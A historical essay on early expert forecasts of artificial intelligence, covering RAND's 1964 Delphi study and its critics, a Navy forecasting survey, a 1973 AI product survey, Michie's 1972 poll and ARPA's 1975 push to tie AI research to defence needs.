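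Dalkey (1968) reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that in most cases a wide spread of opinion in the first round narrowed with each later round. A narrow final range is therefore weak evidence that the experts are right, since the procedure tends to produce one whether or not they are. The handicappers had been a better test because their predictions could be checked against the race results.

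### The 1964 study

Helmer and Theodore Gordon, a RAND consultant, ran a much larger exercise from 1963 to 1964, looking up to fifty years ahead. They set up six panels on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. They approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Thirty-five of the 82 were RAND staff and seven were RAND consultants. The outsiders included the physicist Dennis Gabor and the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. Although two of the panels dealt with war and weapons, only one respondent was a military officer.

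Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart. The first was open-ended. The science panel, for instance, had to list inventions that were urgently needed and feasible within fifty years, and Gordon and Helmer condensed its answers into 49 items.

The second questionnaire asked experts to divide 100 percentage points of probability among a row of periods beside each item, ending with a distant one that also covered "never". If an expert gave translation machines 20 points before 1972, 30 from 1972 to 1978, and 50 after that, the running total would reach 50 in 1978, so Gordon and Helmer would record 1978 as his 50-per-cent year. The dates in their report are medians and quartiles of the experts' 50-per-cent years.

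In the third round, the researchers told the science panel that it roughly agreed on ten items and invited objections. They also sent back 17 of the disputed items, some reworded, and asked anyone whose date was far from the majority's to explain why. The last questionnaire gave the majority view and the minority's reasons. In these later rounds, the experts directly gave the years by which they felt 50 per cent and 90 per cent sure. The war panel instead received fixed dates and estimated the probabilities. Its median estimate was a 10 per cent chance of another major war within ten years.

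An expert who gave 1980 as the 50-per-cent year for an event thought it as likely to happen after 1980 as before, so he was not necessarily wrong if the event came later. On items with medians up to 2000, the 90-per-cent year was typically 1.8 times as far from 1964 as the 50-per-cent year. An item with a median of 1990, 26 years ahead, would therefore reach 90 per cent in about 2011.

Gordon and Helmer made this mistake easier when they summarised the results. They described the world of 1984 by collecting the most significant developments the panels expected by then, and wrote that automatic translating machines "will" help worldwide communication. An event with a median date of 1984 had only an even chance of happening by then. If ten such events were independent, the chance that all ten would happen by 1984 was about one in a thousand. Gordon and Helmer did say in the report that nobody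 could vouch for its predictions, but a planner who read only the description of 1984 would have taken the dates for much firmer forecasts than the experts had given.

### What the panels expected from machines

The automation panel dealt with most of the questions about AI, and the science panel considered two of the same subjects. Gordon and Helmer plotted the dates for translation on charts without printing the years. But the charts list events by median date, so neighbouring items with known dates show roughly where translation falls.

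| Item | Panel | Median 50-per-cent year | Quartiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated language translators | Science | Between 1971 and 1975 | Plotted only |
| Automatic language translator with correct grammar | Automation | Between 1974 and 1979 | Plotted only |
| Widespread automatic decision making by management, for industrial and national planning | Automation | 1979 | 1977–1997 |
| A machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150 | Automation | 1990 | 1984–2000 |
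| Direct interaction between brain and computer that extends a person's intelligence | Automation | 2010 | 1985–2600 |
| The same | Science | 2020 | 1990–never |

The panels' dates for translation are surprisingly early, given Bar-Hillel's warning four years before. ALPAC's discouraging report came out two years after the study. The panels expected translation sooner than many tasks that now look easier, including automated rapid transit.

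The panel disagreed seriously about management decisions. The median forecast for widespread automatic planning was 1979, but a quarter of the panel expected it by 1977 and another quarter did not expect it until after 1997. Across the whole study, the lower quartile was typically two thirds as far away as the median, and the upper quartile five thirds as far, which gives a range from 1974 to 1989 for an event expected in 1979, 15 years ahead. The lower quartile for management decisions was therefore unusually close to the median, and the upper quartile unusually far from it.

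The panels hardly agreed about linking brains to computers. Gordon and Helmer cited it as an example of a disagreement that lasted through every round. A planner could conclude little from a range of 1985 to 2600 except that the experts did not know.

The automation panel's median dates for automatic interpretation of medical symptoms and for robots that collect rubbish or do housework fell between 1979 and 1990. The panel expected automated highways and self-steering cars between 1990 and 2010, after the machine with a very high IQ score but before the brain link.

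Gordon and Helmer suggested military uses for these civilian items. They thought automatic management decisions might improve weapons procurement and help direct combat, and that a brain link would let commanders use computers better in tactical decisions. The panels had not forecast these uses, so the dates in the table apply only to the civilian versions.

### Computers and robot sentries on the battlefield

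The weapons panel suggested 58 developments. Gordon and Helmer kept 32, after most of the panel had judged the rest infeasible, ineffective or both. Military secrecy kept members who knew about current projects from saying much, so the others had to guess. Gordon and Helmer thought that a classified survey would have given more reliable dates.

Two of the 32 items involve machines that process information on or about the battlefield. Their dates, too, appear only on a graph, but other parts of the report narrow them down. The typical weapon on the list was expected in about ten years, or around 1974. The report's description of 1984 also includes a "highly automated tactical capability".

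| Item | Place in the list of 32 | Median date of operational readiness | Quartiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate intelligence correlation through use of computers | 14th | About 1974 or earlier | Plotted only |
| Automated tactical capability (battlefield computers, robot sentries, TV surveillance) | 19th | Between about 1974 and 1984 | Plotted only |

These dates refer to "operational readiness", which is much closer to a fielded system than to a laboratory prototype. The panel was therefore bold to expect that within about a decade armies would have computers that could piece intelligence reports together. Strategic Air Command's computers had recently been holding data that was three days old.

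The panel also gave separate dates for two cases, one in which present policies continued and one in which the government started a crash programme. For more than half of the weapons, it expected a crash programme to cut the waiting time by at least half. The dates in the table are the members' overall judgements, for which they had to guess how likely a crash programme was. This made their answers less precise, because they were forecasting politics as well as technology.

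### Which items had a test

The IQ machine came closest to having a resolution criterion. The item named a kind of test and a minimum score, and a note explained that "comprehend" meant only that the machine could answer questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The panel therefore did not have to argue about whether machines really understand anything. But the item did not say which IQ test to use, or whether the builders could prepare the machine with earlier versions of the questions. The wording also leaves some doubt about whether a person could first code the drawings by hand, as Evans's ANALOGY program required.

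"Correct grammar" was only a partial test of translation. A critic could check for it, but a machine might produce perfect English sentences that meant something quite different from the Russian. The item also left out which languages and what sort of text it covered. The science panel's version had no requirement for quality, so even the Georgetown program might have qualified.

The other items were less well defined. "Widespread" automatic decision making could mean a tenth of large companies or nearly all of them, and ordering spare parts by computer might or might not count as a management decision. No one specified how much a brain link had to extend a person's intelligence, or what error rate would count as "accurate" intelligence correlation. The item on automated tactics combined three inventions of very different difficulty. A television camera watching a fence needs no intelligence,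 but a robot sentry has to work out whether the man walking towards it is an enemy.

The panel's answers to the IQ item depended heavily on its wording. Gordon and Helmer first asked the automation panel when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and the upper quartile of the answers was "never". They then asked instead when a machine would score above 150 on an IQ test, and the median answer was 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. When they added the note about what "comprehend" meant, the median moved to 1990 and the quartiles to 1984 and 2000.

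They presented this as an example of a clearer question producing better agreement. The new question probably was clearer, but it was also different and easier. A machine can excel at IQ tests without being the most significant intelligence on earth, and they had added a note that the machine need not understand anything in the ordinary sense. In the last questionnaire, they also passed on an argument from people who expected the machine sooner because they thought problems such as general pattern recognition would be solved by then. Because the wording and the arguments changed together, it's impossible to tell how far anybody had changed his mind about the technology.

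### How much the experts really agreed

When Gordon and Helmer asked a question more than once, the final interquartile range of the answers was typically five eighths as wide as the first. The automation panel's answers converged least, with a final range typically 73 per cent as wide as the first.

Even that figure is hard to interpret because the panel kept changing. It returned 10 questionnaires in the first round, 10 in the second, 15 in the third and 19 in the last. The participation figures in the appendix add up to 26 people, of whom four answered all four questionnaires and 11 answered just one. Much of the difference between the first and last answers could therefore be due to different people answering. The weapons panel changed less, and 10 of its 25 members answered every questionnaire.

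Gordon and Helmer admitted that many of their questions, "perhaps even a majority", were ambiguous, and that they had asked for a single date for things that would develop gradually. They had also counted answers from volunteers who belonged to other panels. One respondent complained that he would rather have one expert's opinion than several diluted by a crowd of incompetent guessers. Gordon and Helmer suggested asking people to rate their own competence on each question, though they did not know how to compare one person's rating with another's.

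A more interesting worry was that a forecast might change the thing it predicted. Suppose that a translation machine has a 20 per cent chance of arriving by 1980 if the panel publishes a forecast of zero, and that every extra percentage point in the published forecast attracts enough money to add half a point to the true chance. If the panel publishes the probability *x*, the true probability is then:

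f(x) = 0.2 + 0.5x

The panel can still publish a correct forecast by choosing the value at which f(x) = x, which is 0.4. Gordon and Helmer used this kind of argument to show that forecasting an event that depends on the forecast is not logically circular. But they accepted that an expert might be tempted to give the answer he wanted people to act on. In this example, a researcher who wanted the money could persuade the panel to publish 90 per cent, and the true chance would rise to 65 per cent. His forecast would be much too high, but it would have served its purpose. The temptation is obvious when the agency reading the forecast also pays for the research.

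### Sackman's attack and the case for Delphi

In 1974, RAND published *Delphi Assessment*, a harsh report on its own method. Harold Sackman, who wrote it under an Air Force contract, examined about 150 Delphi studies and compared the usual procedure with professional standards for questionnaires, including those of the American Psychological Association. He concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and that governments and companies should stop using it until experiments had shown that it worked.

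Sackman objected partly to the questions, saying that vague ones gave ambiguous results and that long lists of them encouraged snap judgements on complex matters. He also thought that Delphi directors had no consistent way to decide who was an expert, and he found considerable evidence that the answers of experts and laymen were indistinguishable in many cases. In his 1975 book *Delphi Critique*, he changed "many cases" to "most cases". If that is right, using a panel of distinguished experts makes a forecast more prestigious but adds little knowledge to it.

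Sackman also described the final agreement as "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". A member who sees that his answer is outside the interquartile range has to explain it in writing if he keeps it, but can avoid this by moving to the middle. Sackman wondered whether directors should publish the full spread of opinion, including the first-round answers, instead of only interquartile ranges.

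His most serious objection was that hardly anybody checked the answers against events. Without such checks, he argued, there was no reason to trust Delphi forecasts, however many studies had used the method. The 1964 study supports him here, since it measured in some detail how far the panels converged, but nobody could yet know whether they were right.

Sackman acknowledged that his evidence had limits. He had not read all of the hundreds of published studies, and he wrote that the unreliability of most Delphi results was "suggested, but not proven". He also did not compare Delphi with other forecasting methods, such as extending a trend. He had good grounds for saying that no one had shown Delphi to be accurate, but he had not shown that a planner would do better with another method.

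The best defence of Delphi is a comparison with the ordinary way officials use expert advice. Gordon and Helmer had already argued in 1964 that vague questions, questionable experts and bias are at least as common there. A committee of advisers has all these problems, and usually a dominant chairman too. Gerald Eisbernd, an Air Force major who studied the method in 1974, added in *The Use of the Delphi Method Within the Defense Department* that planners cannot do without forecasts. They can only choose, he wrote, between an open forecast that others can examine and one that a single person makes subconsciously.

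This is a good reason to prefer Delphi to an adviser's private hunch. It's a weaker reply to Sackman's proposal to bring in specialists who could design better questionnaires and test them properly, and it doesn't justify treating the median of 19 answers to a vague question as a scientific prediction.

Eisbernd also found little sign in the unclassified literature that the Defense Department had used Delphi, even though the method came from a think tank that the Air Force set up and hundreds of studies in business and government had adopted it. Specialists in computing and AI, however, took part in several more Delphi panels after 1964.

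### RAND looks back in 2020

Bauman (2020) reviewed the forecast in a short article on RAND's website, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* She concluded that many of the predictions had come true, including artificial organs and oral contraceptives. She listed population among the misses, because the panel had expected about 8 billion people by 2100 and there were already 7.8 billion in 2020.

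Some of Bauman's other examples don't quite match the original. She writes that one panellist predicted the control of gravity and the lifting of enemy troops off the ground. But the science panel's median date for controlling gravity was before 2100, so at least half of the members gave it an even chance by then. Gordon and Helmer added the floating troops as a possible military use. She also notes that nobody has yet put information directly into a human brain, though Pentagon researchers have done so with mice. But the panel's median date for educating people in that way was 2600, so its absence in 2020 doesn't count against the forecast.

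On AI, Bauman counts automated translators as a success and adds that robots have eliminated some jobs. She does not mention the IQ machine, automatic management decisions or robot sentries. She is right about translation if the question is only whether such machines would ever exist. But RAND had asked the experts about timing, and the panels had given even odds on dates in the 1970s. Bauman does not say when translation became good enough to count, so her article can't show whether the experts knew anything about timing.

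## Asking specialists for dates and probabilities, 1967–1973

RAND's 1964 panels included science-fiction writers and volunteers who answered questions outside their own fields. Three other surveys in the next ten years used narrower questions and respondents closer to the work. A Navy supply command asked about information processing, four researchers in California asked AI specialists about future products, and a poll of British and American computer scientists covered machines as intelligent as an adult human.

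### The Navy's 485 events

The Naval Supply Systems Command needed computers for good record-keeping more immediately than it needed computers that reasoned. In 1968 George Bernstein, of its research and development division, collected experts' judgements on the next fifteen years of information processing. His report, published in January 1969, lists 485 predicted events in 14 categories. He called his method SEER, for System for Event Evaluation. *Annotated Bibliography on Technological Forecasting* (Gray and Nagy, 1974), a guide for planners at the Social Security Administration, describes it as a modified form of Delphi.

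SEER had two rounds, whereas a RAND panel usually answered four questionnaires. In the first round, experts from the equipment industry listed events they anticipated. A panel then judged each event on the list. RAND's science panel had started without a list, so Bernstein's procedure saved the SEER panel a good deal of work. But it also meant that the panel mostly considered events equipment makers had already thought of.

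The loss of the later rounds may not have mattered much. Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, describes a 1964 experiment in which RAND staff estimated numbers that the experimenters could look up in an almanac. One group answered four times and saw information about the other members' answers between rounds. A control group answered twice and saw nothing. For each question, the experimenters measured the error as

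error = |log(x / T)|

where *x* is the group's median and *T* is the true number. On this measure, an estimate of twice the true number is exactly as bad as an estimate of half of it. The group that saw the feedback agreed more closely, but its second answers were no more accurate than the control group's. The control group's answers also converged, although its members had only had a chance to think again.

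Brown also reports an experiment by Robert Campbell in which students forecast 16 economic series for the first quarter of 1966. Those who used Delphi did better than those who talked freely among themselves. Perhaps Delphi helps mainly because the participants don't meet, though testing students or using almanac questions is very different from asking experts to predict new technology.

The most useful part of SEER was that it asked for three dates for each event, by which the event would have a 20, a 50 and a 90 per cent chance of having happened. For example, a panel member who gave 1972, 1976 and 1985 for a machine that reads handwritten supply requests would think it had a 30 per cent chance of arriving between 1972 and 1976, a 40 per cent chance of arriving between 1976 and 1985, and a 10 per cent chance of arriving later or never. An officer worried that a rival might get the machine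 first should plan around 1972, while one who intends to dismiss his clerks when it arrives should wait until 1985.

Having three dates for each event also allows a better test of the panel's forecasts. If its probabilities were sound, about 97 of the 485 events should have happened by their 20-per-cent dates, 242 by their 50-per-cent dates and 436 by their 90-per-cent dates. In August 1973 a reviewer at the Social Security Administration took a "cursory" look at several categories and wrote that most events were happening when the panel had predicted, or earlier.

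Whether this result counts as a success depends on which of the three dates the reviewer used. If clearly more than half of the events had happened by their 50-per-cent dates, the panel had been too cautious. If the reviewer used the 90-per-cent dates, "most" might mean six in ten, and the panel had been much too optimistic. The reviewer also checked only five years after the panel answered. An event due in 1980 could already have happened early but could not yet be late, so including such events would have made the panel look more accurate than it was.

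Panel members also rated each event from 1 to 9 for feasibility and, separately, for desirability. An analyst can look for wishful thinking by checking whether members gave the earliest dates to the events they rated most desirable. Such a pattern wouldn't prove bias, because people spend money on what they want and so make it arrive sooner, but it would show which forecasts to examine more closely.

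Bernstein then built what he called Event Relationship Models, which connected each event to others that it needed or that would help it along. Suppose the Navy wants a storeroom computer that takes spoken orders. It needs a speech recogniser and a memory large enough for the catalogue, and the panel gives each an even chance of existing by 1976. If the two are independent, the chance of having both is:

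0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

If a system needs two parts and a panel gives one of them a 50 per cent chance of being ready by 1976, the chance of having both by then can't be more than 50 per cent, even if they depend on the same research. A panel that also gives the whole system a 70 per cent chance by 1976 has contradicted itself, and a planner can discover this before then.

Bernstein concluded that the hardware of 1969 had few gaps except in communications and in getting information into the machine. He thought people had more to learn about using and managing computers than about making them.

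### Products for an imaginary company

The second survey, *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973), dealt with AI itself. It asked specialists when hypothetical AI products would exist as prototypes and when companies would sell them. Oscar Firschein and Martin Fischler worked at Lockheed's research laboratory, and their co-authors, Stephen Coles and Jay Tenenbaum, worked at SRI, which had built Shakey.

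They took a list of 21 products to a workshop of engineers in San Francisco. The engineers had to imagine they were advising "International Artificial Intelligence Products, Inc.", a company that had hired some of the best people in the field and now needed products to sell. The engineers agreed that 13 of the products, including a machine that used the brain and eyes of an animal, were feasible and likely to be available within 15 years.

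Meanwhile, 41 AI experts took part in a Delphi study with three rounds. The four researchers described some of the results in IEEE Spectrum (1974), an engineering magazine, where they gave rounded dates for prototypes, without the spread of the answers or the commercial dates. These are the products closest to military needs, or to reasoning and perception in general:

| Product | What it had to do | What machines could do in 1974 | Prototype expected |
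|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification system | Recognise a person by voice, fingerprints or face | Tell apart 50 to 100 faces, voices or fingerprints | Late 1970s |
| Industrial robot | Inspect and assemble products in many kinds of factory, using sight | Repeat preprogrammed movements, mostly without feedback | About 1980 |
| Universal game player | Learn a new game as a person would, and play at any level up to master | Play a few games, each with its own program | By 1980 |
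| Automatic diagnostician | Diagnose patients from tests and their answers to questions | Suggest diagnoses in fields that people had programmed one by one | About 1980 |
| Automated intelligence system | Monitor incoming data, connect facts and draw useful inferences | Search for links between facts that people had selected and encoded | Early 1980s |
| Talking typewriter | Type normal speech with no more errors than a human typist | Transcribe 50 to 100 separate words | Mid-1980s |

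The automated intelligence system is the closest of these to what a military headquarters would have wanted, although "intelligence" in its name means human intelligence rather than spying. It was far beyond the machines of 1974, which still needed a person to decide which incoming facts were relevant and write them in a form the program could use. A machine that did this for itself would need a good deal of common sense, and the panel expected a prototype in less than ten years.

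The gap was large for identification too, because mistakes multiply with the number of people on file. Suppose a machine compares a visitor's face with each stored face and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly declaring a match each time. With *n* faces on file, the chance of at least one false match is:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

That is about 10 per cent with 100 faces and over 99 per cent with 5,000. A system that works well for a small office might therefore be useless for guarding a naval base. But the item allows voices, fingerprints or faces, so a machine that could handle only the easiest of these would fulfil the forecast.

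The authors knew most of the reasons for doubt. In IEEE Spectrum they mentioned the critic's comparison with a man who climbs a tree to reach the moon, and warned that people tend to expect too much of the near future and too little of the distant one. They also listed basic problems that nobody had solved. No program could work out for itself the best way to represent a problem. Theorem-proving programs slowed down as they received more facts, because they couldn't ignore the irrelevant ones. No program could reliably follow their example of a complaint about a car running over a toy in a driveway, in which "it" refers first to the accident, then to the toy and finally to the driveway.

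This list is hard to reconcile with a forecast of prototypes in the early 1980s. The panel may have expected researchers to solve these problems quickly, or it may have imagined prototypes that avoided them by sticking to one subject. The diagnostician could avoid them by covering only one disease. But a universal game player has to play many different games, and a talking typewriter has to handle whatever people say to it.

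There were also problems with the panel. The three rounds took each expert about five hours. Some disagreed with parts of the Delphi approach but didn't think revising the questionnaire was worth the effort, so they answered half-heartedly. The panelists also rated their own expertise, and their answers clustered around "moderately expert". The researchers suspected that real experts were being modest and novices were exaggerating.

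How people rate their own expertise matters if the organisers want to give more weight to those who know more. Suppose two leading speech researchers expect the talking typewriter in 1995 and six people with a passing interest expect it in 1980. If each researcher's answer counts three times, the two dates tie. If all eight call themselves moderately expert, 1980 wins by six to two. Firschein and his colleagues tried to correct the ratings, using a technique from the Institute for the Future, but they didn't think there was a valid way to overcome the problem.

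Three of the products are specific enough to judge. The forecast of a universal game player failed. Its list of games included Go, but in 1980 no program could play Go anywhere near master level, and no computer beat a leading Go professional until 2016. Nor could anyone in 1980 teach a program a new game simply by explaining it. The talking typewriter was also late. Dragon Systems launched its general-purpose dictation product in 1997, more than a decade after the panel expected a prototype.

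The panel's forecast for the industrial robot was more accurate. By 1974 General Motors had demonstrated a system that used vision to line up a wheel with the studs on its hub, so a laboratory prototype that did one job existed six years before the panel's date. But the panel had described a single robot that could inspect and assemble goods in a wide variety of factories, and its date was far too early for that.

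### Michie's poll and its missing middle

In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, published in February 1973, Donald Michie of the Department of Machine Intelligence at Edinburgh reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in AI or close to it (Michie, 1973). In 1972 they had estimated how many years it would be before there was a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level".

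Michie showed the results only on a graph. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, a summary by a group that studies AI forecasts, describes a rough three-way split among 20 years, 50 years and more than 50. Almost nobody expected such a machine in less than 20 years. Michie didn't explain how the pollsters chose the 67 respondents, and it isn't clear whether he ran the poll himself.

Taking the three-way split literally gives a simple example of what a median can conceal:

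| Answer | People | Place in order |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years (1992) | 22 | 1st–22nd |
| 50 years (2022) | 23 | 23rd–45th |
| More than 50 years | 22 | 46th–67th |

The median is the 34th answer, 50 years. A report in the style of Gordon and Helmer would therefore give 2022 as the experts' date, although two thirds of them chose a different answer. The interquartile range runs from the 17th answer to the 51st, or from 1992 to an unknown date after 2022. If only 12 people had answered 20 years instead of 50, the median date would have been 1992, three decades earlier.

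The median would also stay at 2022 in a much more divided group. Suppose 33 people answer 20 years, one answers 50, and 33 answer more than 50. One large group expects young researchers to see the machine before they retire and the other doesn't, but the median is the answer of the one person who agrees with neither. A planner would do better to ask the two groups what they disagree about.

The real split was probably less even than the table suggests. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, pointed out that almost three quarters of the predictions had not yet been proved wrong in January 2015. The 20-year answers had expired by then, but the 50-year answers had another seven years to run, so only a little more than a quarter of the answers can have been for 20 years or less. The median was still 50 years unless more than half of the group chose the longest answer, which doesn't fit a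 rough three-way split. Grace used the poll as evidence that specialists of the early 1970s were less optimistic than their reputation suggests.

"Adult human level" was a poor criterion for judging whether a forecast had come true, because one person could have meant a machine that understood ordinary English and another a machine that could do any adult's job. Michie had a more precise test for a smaller goal, a system that could represent its surroundings, form plans, look for the information it needed, recover from mistakes, cope with messy conditions, accept new goals and learn general lessons from experience.

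The computer that guided Apollo to the Moon passed only the third of these tests, since its programmers had supplied a routine for every likely situation. Michie thought a robot sent to the tobacconist would have a harder job, because the stairs might be blocked or the front door locked. Researchers had already built experimental systems that could do each of the seven things to some extent, though they understood least about learning general lessons. Michie expected primitive systems combining all seven to appear fairly soon, but he left open how long they would take to approach human level.

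The poll also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. In June 1972 Michie and nine other men had met at Villa Serbelloni in Italy to discuss dangers from intelligent machines. The historical study *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents* argues that these men were disingenuous in claiming it was too early to speculate about the effects of their research, and that they made the claim partly because they feared for their funding. If so, researchers had reasons to put some developments far in the future as well as reasons to promise others soon. However, this evidence concerns only the ten men at the conference, and the 67 people polled may have had quite different motives.

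### Were specialists more cautious?

The AI specialists were not clearly more cautious about medicine than RAND's panels. The specialists expected a prototype diagnostician in about 1980, while RAND's median date for the automatic interpretation of medical symptoms fell between 1979 and 1990. But RAND's item didn't specify a stage of development. If the RAND panel was thinking of a machine in use in ordinary hospitals, the two groups may have agreed.

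The AI specialists gave a later date than RAND's weapons panel for computers that could connect scattered information. The RAND panel expected computers that accurately correlated intelligence reports to be ready for operational use by about 1974. The specialists expected only a prototype of their automated intelligence system in the early 1980s. The later date suggests caution, but their system also had a harder task, since it had to draw inferences and reach new insights on any subject. RAND's might only have had to notice that two reports mentioned the same ship.

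The forecasts differ most on general intelligence. RAND's automation panel gave a median date of 1990 for a machine that scored above 150 on an IQ test, while the date for an adult-level machine in Michie's poll was roughly 2022. But a machine could do well on IQ tests and still be unable to do everyday things such as getting to a shop. Michie's question was harder than the one about IQ tests and probably easier than RAND's earlier one about the most significant intelligence on earth, so differences in difficulty could explain the whole gap.

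In 1964 the RAND panel put automatic interpretation of symptoms at least 15 years away, which meant 1979 or later. In 1973 the AI experts thought a prototype diagnostician was about seven years away, which meant around 1980. Whatever the experts had learned about the difficulty of AI between the two surveys hadn't persuaded them to move the date back.

Michie, at least, had learned from the failure of machine translation. He wrote that the people behind the early projects had wrongly assumed that a machine could translate a text without understanding its subject. He took an example from Terry Winograd of MIT, in which city councilmen refuse a group of women a permit for a demonstration either "because they feared violence" or "because they advocated revolution". Readers need to know something about politics to tell that "they" means the councilmen in the first case and the women in the second.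 Michie thought that translating any text might require all the knowledge its author had.

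## The 1975 effort to link AI research to defence needs

In April 1975, researchers paid by ARPA had to explain what the Defense Department could do with their work. George Heilmeier, the agency's new director, wanted results that the armed forces could use. J.C.R. Licklider, who was running IPTO for a second time, had warned leading AI researchers of the trouble on 2 April. He asked them for a road map, a plan linking research goals to applications and, where possible, to dates. Their drafts were due at noon on Friday 11 April, before a meeting in Washington the following Monday.

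### What Heilmeier wanted

Just after Easter, Licklider sent a warning that ARPA's leaders increasingly favoured research that had a military "buyer" ready to take it over. Heilmeier had come from the Pentagon office that oversees defence research, and Licklider thought Heilmeier had heard a lot of criticism of IPTO there. Licklider conceded that it was natural for a new director to ask how AI research had improved national defence. Unfortunately, most people who heard that question answered "I don't know" or even "nothing".

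Licklider put ARPA's spending on basic AI research at more than $50 million over more than ten years. An outline of the issues behind the road map gave more than $35 million over ten years. Both statements can be true, but neither paper explains which spending its figure includes. The outline also included a guess that ARPA supplied about 75 per cent of the field's support, so a new director at one agency could change the direction of most American AI research.

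IPTO argued in its defence that AI laboratories had helped create several basic programming techniques and time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once. It also pointed to programs that performed as well as human specialists, such as DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules, and MACSYMA, which did algebra and calculus. Licklider admitted that administrators really wanted to know where the intelligent weapons were, and that this didn't answer them.

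He listed the things that Heilmeier thought IPTO could do for the Defense Department:

- Get computers to read Morse code through noise and other Morse signals.
- Get them to detect key words in a stream of speech.
- Develop systems that understand speech, if the armed forces had a clear use for them.
- Solve the department's "software problem".
- Make a real contribution to command and control.
- Help another ARPA office with sonar.

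The first two items would be testable if they specified an error rate. "A real contribution" was too vague to test, and none of the six items had a date. Licklider's own list included automatic interpretation of photographs, conversation with computers in natural speech, and a system to guide poorly trained mechanics through repairs. The two men disagreed less about which applications would be useful than about how to develop them. Heilmeier asked who needed an application and would pay for it now, whereas Licklider expected more from new general methods.

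After a meeting on 31 March, Heilmeier's instructions became quite specific. ARPA would stop funding AI as open-ended research and redirect most of the work towards testing what the field could do for defence. It hoped the National Science Foundation or other agencies would pay for more of the basic research. The AI budget would stay the same for the time being but would also have to cover applications.

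### Bad data in command systems

Les Earnest, by then at Stanford's AI laboratory, had spent nine years designing command and intelligence systems, "or attempting to". In *A Look up the Road to AI* (Earnest, 1975), he recalled that the Air Force and others had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in the idea that fast decisions required computers. The resulting systems generally produced information more slowly and less accurately than the earlier manual methods, and needed more staff.

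Earnest thought the main problem was how computers dealt with wrong or missing data. Suppose one message puts a destroyer off Norfolk at noon, and another puts it 400 miles away at four o'clock. A program that only files messages will store both positions. An officer sees that the ship would have had to travel at 100 miles an hour. He suspects that a time is wrong or that someone confused the destroyer with a similar ship, so he treats both reports as doubtful and asks a patrol aircraft to look. He has used common-sense reasoning, kept track of his uncertainty and planned how to get the missing information.

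Earnest wanted computers to have those abilities. Until they were as resilient as people, he wrote, they "cannot play a major role" in command and intelligence. Bigger and faster machines would just collect and spread more bad information. The forecast has a condition instead of a date, and it is hard to score because "a major role" is undefined. It is most convincing for systems that combine reports from many people, as in the destroyer example. A computer that follows aircraft on radar gets its data from an instrument and can be very useful without common sense.

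He did suggest some improvements that could come sooner. A program that understood simple English could help officers question a database without an expert beside them. It could also link files, so an officer could ask which pilots had flown aircraft fitted with a certain pump without knowing that the answer required both flight and parts records.

Earnest also tried to explain why working techniques reached the troops so slowly. SRI had just surveyed possible military uses of AI, and its list reminded him of lists from ten years earlier. Most of the technology needed to at least partly automate the tasks had existed all that time. He believed a main reason for the delay was a shortage of good interactive computers at military installations.

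### Winston on analogy and vision

Winston, who replied from MIT, thought that people understand abstract subjects largely by analogy with simple physical ones, in which things "support, push, fill, and float". His example was explaining electricity in terms of water pipes. Pressure corresponds to voltage (*V*), the flow of water to current (*I*), and a narrow pipe to resistance (*R*). In a simple circuit,

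I = V / R

so doubling the voltage doubles the current, much as raising the pressure drives more water through a pipe. Somebody who knows how water behaves can make a fair guess about a circuit before learning any electrical theory. But he must also know where the analogy stops. If he cuts a pipe, water pours out, while if he cuts a wire, the current stops.

Evans's 1964 program compared drawings that a person had already coded for it. Winston's kind of analogy needed a large stock of knowledge about ordinary objects, which machines did not have. If he was right, a machine could not reason by analogy about an abstract subject such as military strategy until it had a good deal of common sense about the physical world. He saw this as a problem of representation, meaning how to store knowledge so that a program can find and match it. He complained that everyone talked about representation but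 almost nobody did anything about it.

He was most cautious about vision. MIT had worked "like hell" on it and had collected 20 or 30 methods, but its researchers still felt they had barely begun. Simple vision seemed harder than simple language. He distrusted proposals that used rivers and vehicle tracks as examples, because the first part of such a problem is easy to solve at a blackboard, but then one gets stuck. He expected image understanding to need enormous amounts of computation, which would probably become available within ten years, but he did not promise that programs would be able to see even then.

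Winston also opposed a crash programme because he did not think doubling the number of researchers would double the results. But he expected to argue about this with Jay Tenenbaum of SRI, and admitted that Tenenbaum might persuade him. He was much more willing to make promises about programs that let people query large databases in English. He wrote that researchers in that area could "promise to put up or shut up" at far less risk.

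He was also cautious because researchers tended to work on the easiest of the ten problems that a project had to solve. Earlier workers had tried their programs on scores of analogy questions or hundreds of calculus problems, but some recent theses used a single example so simple that any method would have worked on it.

### Plans without dates

In 1957 Simon had predicted that a computer would win the chess championship within ten years. In 1975 Newell and Simon wrote that it was easier to define promising directions than specific goals. They saw advantages in a goal such as playing expert chess, because one can tell whether a program has reached it and it pushes research towards practical use. But judging research only by such goals ignores what people learn from systems that fail. They thought AI had progressed most on well-structured problems, which have clear rules and aims, and perhaps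 least on coordinating perception with movement. They hoped that more systems would do real work in "the next period", but did not say how long that was.

Nilsson replied that SRI had no road map for AI. He could not bring himself to write "the usual trite-isms" again, and was almost willing to agree to anybody else's scientific plan. Instead, he offered SRI's plan for one project, a computer-based consultant, as an example of a good plan. He also objected to the standard ARPA was using to judge the field. As he understood it, the agency had originally wanted centres of excellence, not quick applications, and it now had those centres. Heilmeier's recent message to Congress listed target identification, ocean monitoring and several other projects outside IPTO that would need advanced information processing, so Nilsson thought it prudent to keep some of the centres working on basic technology.

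Amarel, of Rutgers University, was the most willing to name applications. He listed seven that he believed researchers could approach "now":

- interpreting underwater signals
- diagnosing faults in equipment
- helping intelligence analysts to find patterns, for instance in a country's published scientific work
- summarising information and recommending actions when a commander has little time
- logistics and scheduling
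- writing programs from a description of what they should do
- helping scientists and engineers to build mathematical models

"Approach" meant that work could begin, and Amarel did not say when any of it would succeed. He also said each project needed at least one subject expert who would stay with it throughout, rather than only advise at the start. Secrecy made this difficult at universities, so he thought ARPA should seriously consider Feigenbaum's idea of a separate institute for applications.

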